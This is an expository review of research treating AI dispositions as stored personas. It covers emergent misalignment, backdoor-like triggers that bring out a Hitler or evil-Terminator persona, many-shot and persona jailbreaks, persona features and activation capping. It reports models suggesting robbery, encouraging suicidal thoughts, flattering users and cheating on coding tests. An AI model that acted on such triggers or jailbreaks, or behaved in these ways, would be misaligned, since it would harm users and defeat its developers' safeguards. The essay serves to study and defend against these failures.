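A disposition is a tendency, such as flattering people or giving reckless advice, that affects a model's answers on many subjects. Testers can tell whether a prompt has retrieved a fact by checking for the right answer, but no single answer is enough to establish a disposition. If dispositions work like stored patterns, a prompt that contains one part of a character should bring out other parts it didn't mention, just as a Hopfield network can restore a whole pattern from half of it.

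### Selecting one character from many

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), sets out a theory of this kind and credits it largely to earlier writers. A language model has to infer something about who is speaking to predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument. During pretraining it therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to.

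The formal statement in the forum version, *the persona selection model*, treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs an input x with a response y, the odds of character A against character B change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Wolf and colleagues' mixture follows the same rule, but the evidence is a prompt instead of a training example. Suppose the odds of a reckless character start at one to a billion, and that character is twice as likely as a helpful one to produce each example in the prompt. If the examples are independent evidence, thirty of them make the odds about even, and forty make them about 1,000 to 1.

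Training leaves a model with a distribution over characters it could play, so a prompt can shift that distribution further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of an assistant granting harmful requests, which is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant grants all such requests.

The persona theory resembles associative recall in that pretraining stores the characters, partial information picks one out, and the rest of the character follows. But it includes no claim that characters have basins, or that a model's layers return a disturbed activation to the nearest character. It also differs in how cues contribute to recall. Every matching unit in a Hopfield network adds equally to the overlap, whereas under the persona theory a detail that fits every character equally well doesn't help pick one out.

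Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, or that characters explain everything a model does. For example, strings of optimized gibberish can stop a model from refusing, and they suspect that these strings corrupt the simulation rather than suggest a different character. Such a string can elicit the suppressed behavior without being a partial cue for it.

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that the theory may be flexible enough to fit almost any result. The reader's example was models that turn malicious after training on insecure code. Most people who write insecure code are careless, the reader argued, so the theory could also have explained the models staying friendly. One of the authors replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful, which the reader disputed. The author also pointed to a model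 that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, even saying that the United States had 38 states. The reader conceded that this was harder to explain away. They agreed on the results, so the best test of the theory would be a surprising prediction made in advance.

### A persona assembled from 90 answers

The bird names come from Betley and colleagues' (2025) work on what they call weird generalization. Another of their experiments, which Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse, is the closest to pattern completion. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, which many harmless people would also do. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the 3,000 ordinary examples in the training data did not.

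The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question asked for the unusual format, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format.

Training on 90 harmless answers brought out an identity and a set of attitudes, but it changed the model's weights, whereas a cue in a Hopfield network leaves the couplings unchanged. The experiment doesn't show that putting the same answers in a prompt would have this effect on an unmodified model. The cue in the prompt was the answer format, which has nothing to do with Hitler and works like a backdoor trigger. Even if many different training sets could produce the persona, that would not tell us how many prompts retrieve it afterward.

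In a third experiment, the prompt did supply a meaningful part of the cue. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The date had this effect only after training had made the character likely.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to suppress the Hitler persona with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that gives the unwanted answers an innocent explanation. The instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of the ten resulting models used Hitler's name at most 1% of the time, even in the unusual format. Those seven used his name almost every time when the instruction was included.

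The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back the persona at substantial rates. It shares most of its words with the original, so the similar wording mattered more here than the opposite meaning, as it did when a denial led GPT-2 to a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower. The results varied widely between training runs. When the researchers used a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wordings brought back the persona.

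### Emergent misalignment and persona features

The insecure-code result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not produce it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

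They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and tested each one by adding its direction to the model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior in the retrained models.

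Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that narrow training strengthens something the model learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence that the model retrieves one complete character. Wang and colleagues found that different bad-advice datasets produced different mixtures of misbehavior, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Several of the other influential features represented sarcasm. The result looks more like a blend of stored patterns than recall of a single one.

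A little further training reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. Such a quick reversal fits the idea that the insecure-code training had changed which character the model adopted, since so few examples could hardly have taught it good behavior from scratch.

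However, the reversal did not erase all effects of the earlier training. The model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The earlier work on conditional misalignment also showed that, even after 10,000 good examples, prompts resembling the insecure code could still elicit misalignment.

Even when the original training includes good examples, similar cues can retrieve the bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing trip shares only its subject, fish, with the harmful recipes.

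The persona feature can also reveal a change before any test prompt does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test.

### How widely a trained disposition spreads

If training selected a whole character, the new behavior should be about equally common on every subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this in five open models. They trained the models to behave badly in one field and compared the rate of bad behavior there, p(trained), with the rate in another field, p(other). The rates approximately followed

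Φ⁻¹(p(other)) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p(trained)),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. The intercept α and slope β depended on the two fields but were similar across most of the models.

For sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, the two rates were nearly equal. A model that flattered users about legal questions did so about as often when they asked about finance or sports, as it would if training had selected one character. Unsafe advice spread less evenly, and how much it spread depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

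Suppose training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers from 10% to 90%, and the rate of unsafe do-it-yourself answers starts at 2%. A slope of 0.63 would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 33%, and a slope of 0.37 would raise it to about 13%. A model that gives mostly unsafe medical answers but mostly safe do-it-yourself answers has not adopted a single reckless character across both topics.

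How widely a trained behavior spreads across prompts also varies. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two small models four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins in every answer. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. Some behaviors stayed with the prompt used in training, while others appeared under nearly every prompt.

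Zhao and colleagues explain this with the model's default persona, the one it adopts when it receives no special instructions. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activation from its default position. Behaviors learned under more distant prompts spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

They also tested whether distance causes the difference. They trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond as it did by default, which moved its activations closer to the default. They then taught it a new behavior under the playful prompt and measured how much more common the behavior was under that prompt than under others. A small gap means that the behavior spread widely.

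| Behavior taught under the playful prompt | Gap with no earlier adjustment | Gap after moving toward the default | Gap after moving toward another character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 points | 51.3 points | 55.0 to 60.4 points |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 points | 5.6 points | 11.3 to 14.0 points |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 points | −0.1 points | 7.4 to 11.6 points |

Moving toward other characters also narrowed the gap, but by less. Those adjustments had also brought the prompt partway to the default, so the pattern supports the explanation. The conditions of training determined how many prompts could retrieve the behavior, as they did for the invented codes that a model learned in either one format or 53.

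### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 roles and asked it 240 questions in each one. For each role, they averaged the activations from answers in which the model really played the part. The main difference among these averages separated roles such as reviewer and consultant from roles such as bard and ghost. The default Assistant lay near one extreme.

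They defined the Assistant Axis much as other researchers had defined the refusal direction:

**v** = average(default Assistant) − average(role-playing).

A model's position along **v** measures how much it resembles the Assistant. Nearly the same main difference appeared in Gemma 2 27B after pretraining alone, which supports the claim that later training selects from characters the model already has.

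In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To test whether drift predicts harm, Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with different combinations of role and question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15 to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, because the demon complied more often than the angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

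The researchers then limited the drift with activation capping. If **v** has length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted position, each activation **h** becomes

**h**(new) = **h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, an activation at position 7 stays as it is, and one at position 3 moves up to 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to **v** doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the Assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

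Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

The cap acts on an internal state, whatever prompt produced it. One rule can therefore cover many persona prompts that no developer has seen, though not all of them, like a patch applied after the first round of updates in a Hopfield network. The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave about 26 to 35% working. The cap also doesn't remove the other characters from the weights, and it can't stop a harmful answer that the model gives while still close to the Assistant.

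It is less clear that the Assistant is an attractor. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play an insider-trading broker, but after several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the trials. Lu and colleagues interpret this recovery as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But they also found that the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Each ordinary question might therefore bring out the Assistant without anything pulling the model back. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to disturb the activations while keeping the messages the same, as in the tests for activation basins.

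### Conversations that settle into a style

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no human message redirects the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They used a separate text-analysis model to convert each response into a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. By this measure, the different models' conversations started out similar, then moved toward regions characteristic of each model. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly commented on the conversation itself.

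The pattern also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and in selected debates that the researchers repeated three times. These checks are better evidence than the score Ko and Geiping use to show that the areas are separate. The score divides the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbor by the first model's own spread. That squared distance equals

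spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their averages)².

The score therefore can't fall below 1, and Ko and Geiping consider two areas separate when it is above 1. Two models with the same average and spread would score 2. The reported scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and half were below 2.

When different models were paired, on average GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its usual endpoint toward its partner's, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

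Ko and Geiping also discuss the best-known case of convergence, which Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

Such an attractor across turns is different from an attractor across layers. An activation passes through the model's layers once, whereas the same model processes the text of the conversation repeatedly across turns. This repeated processing is closer to Hopfield's repeated update, but it doesn't require any basin in the layers. Ko and Geiping measured only the text, so their results can't show whether such a basin exists.

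A simpler explanation is that each response becomes part of the input for the next, so a model keeps responding to its own habits. Suppose the warmth of each response is 0.8 times the warmth of the one before, plus 1. Conversations that start at 0 and at 10 will both approach 5, reaching 4.94 and 5.06 after 20 responses. The conversation has an attractor, even though each response changes smoothly with the previous one and there is no barrier.

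If each response instead exaggerates the previous one's warmth by 10%, a slight warmth grows almost sevenfold in 20 responses. This feedback could explain the gratitude between copies of Claude. Feedback can also produce cycles. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a text that was repeatedly paraphrased ended up alternating between two versions, as a Hopfield network can when all its units update at once.

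Many opening topics can therefore lead to the same style without each being a cue for a stored persona, because the opening only has to start a conversation that runs long enough for the model's habits to take over. A person who joins the conversation can interrupt this feedback with a single message, but a basin in the layers would still affect the model's next response.
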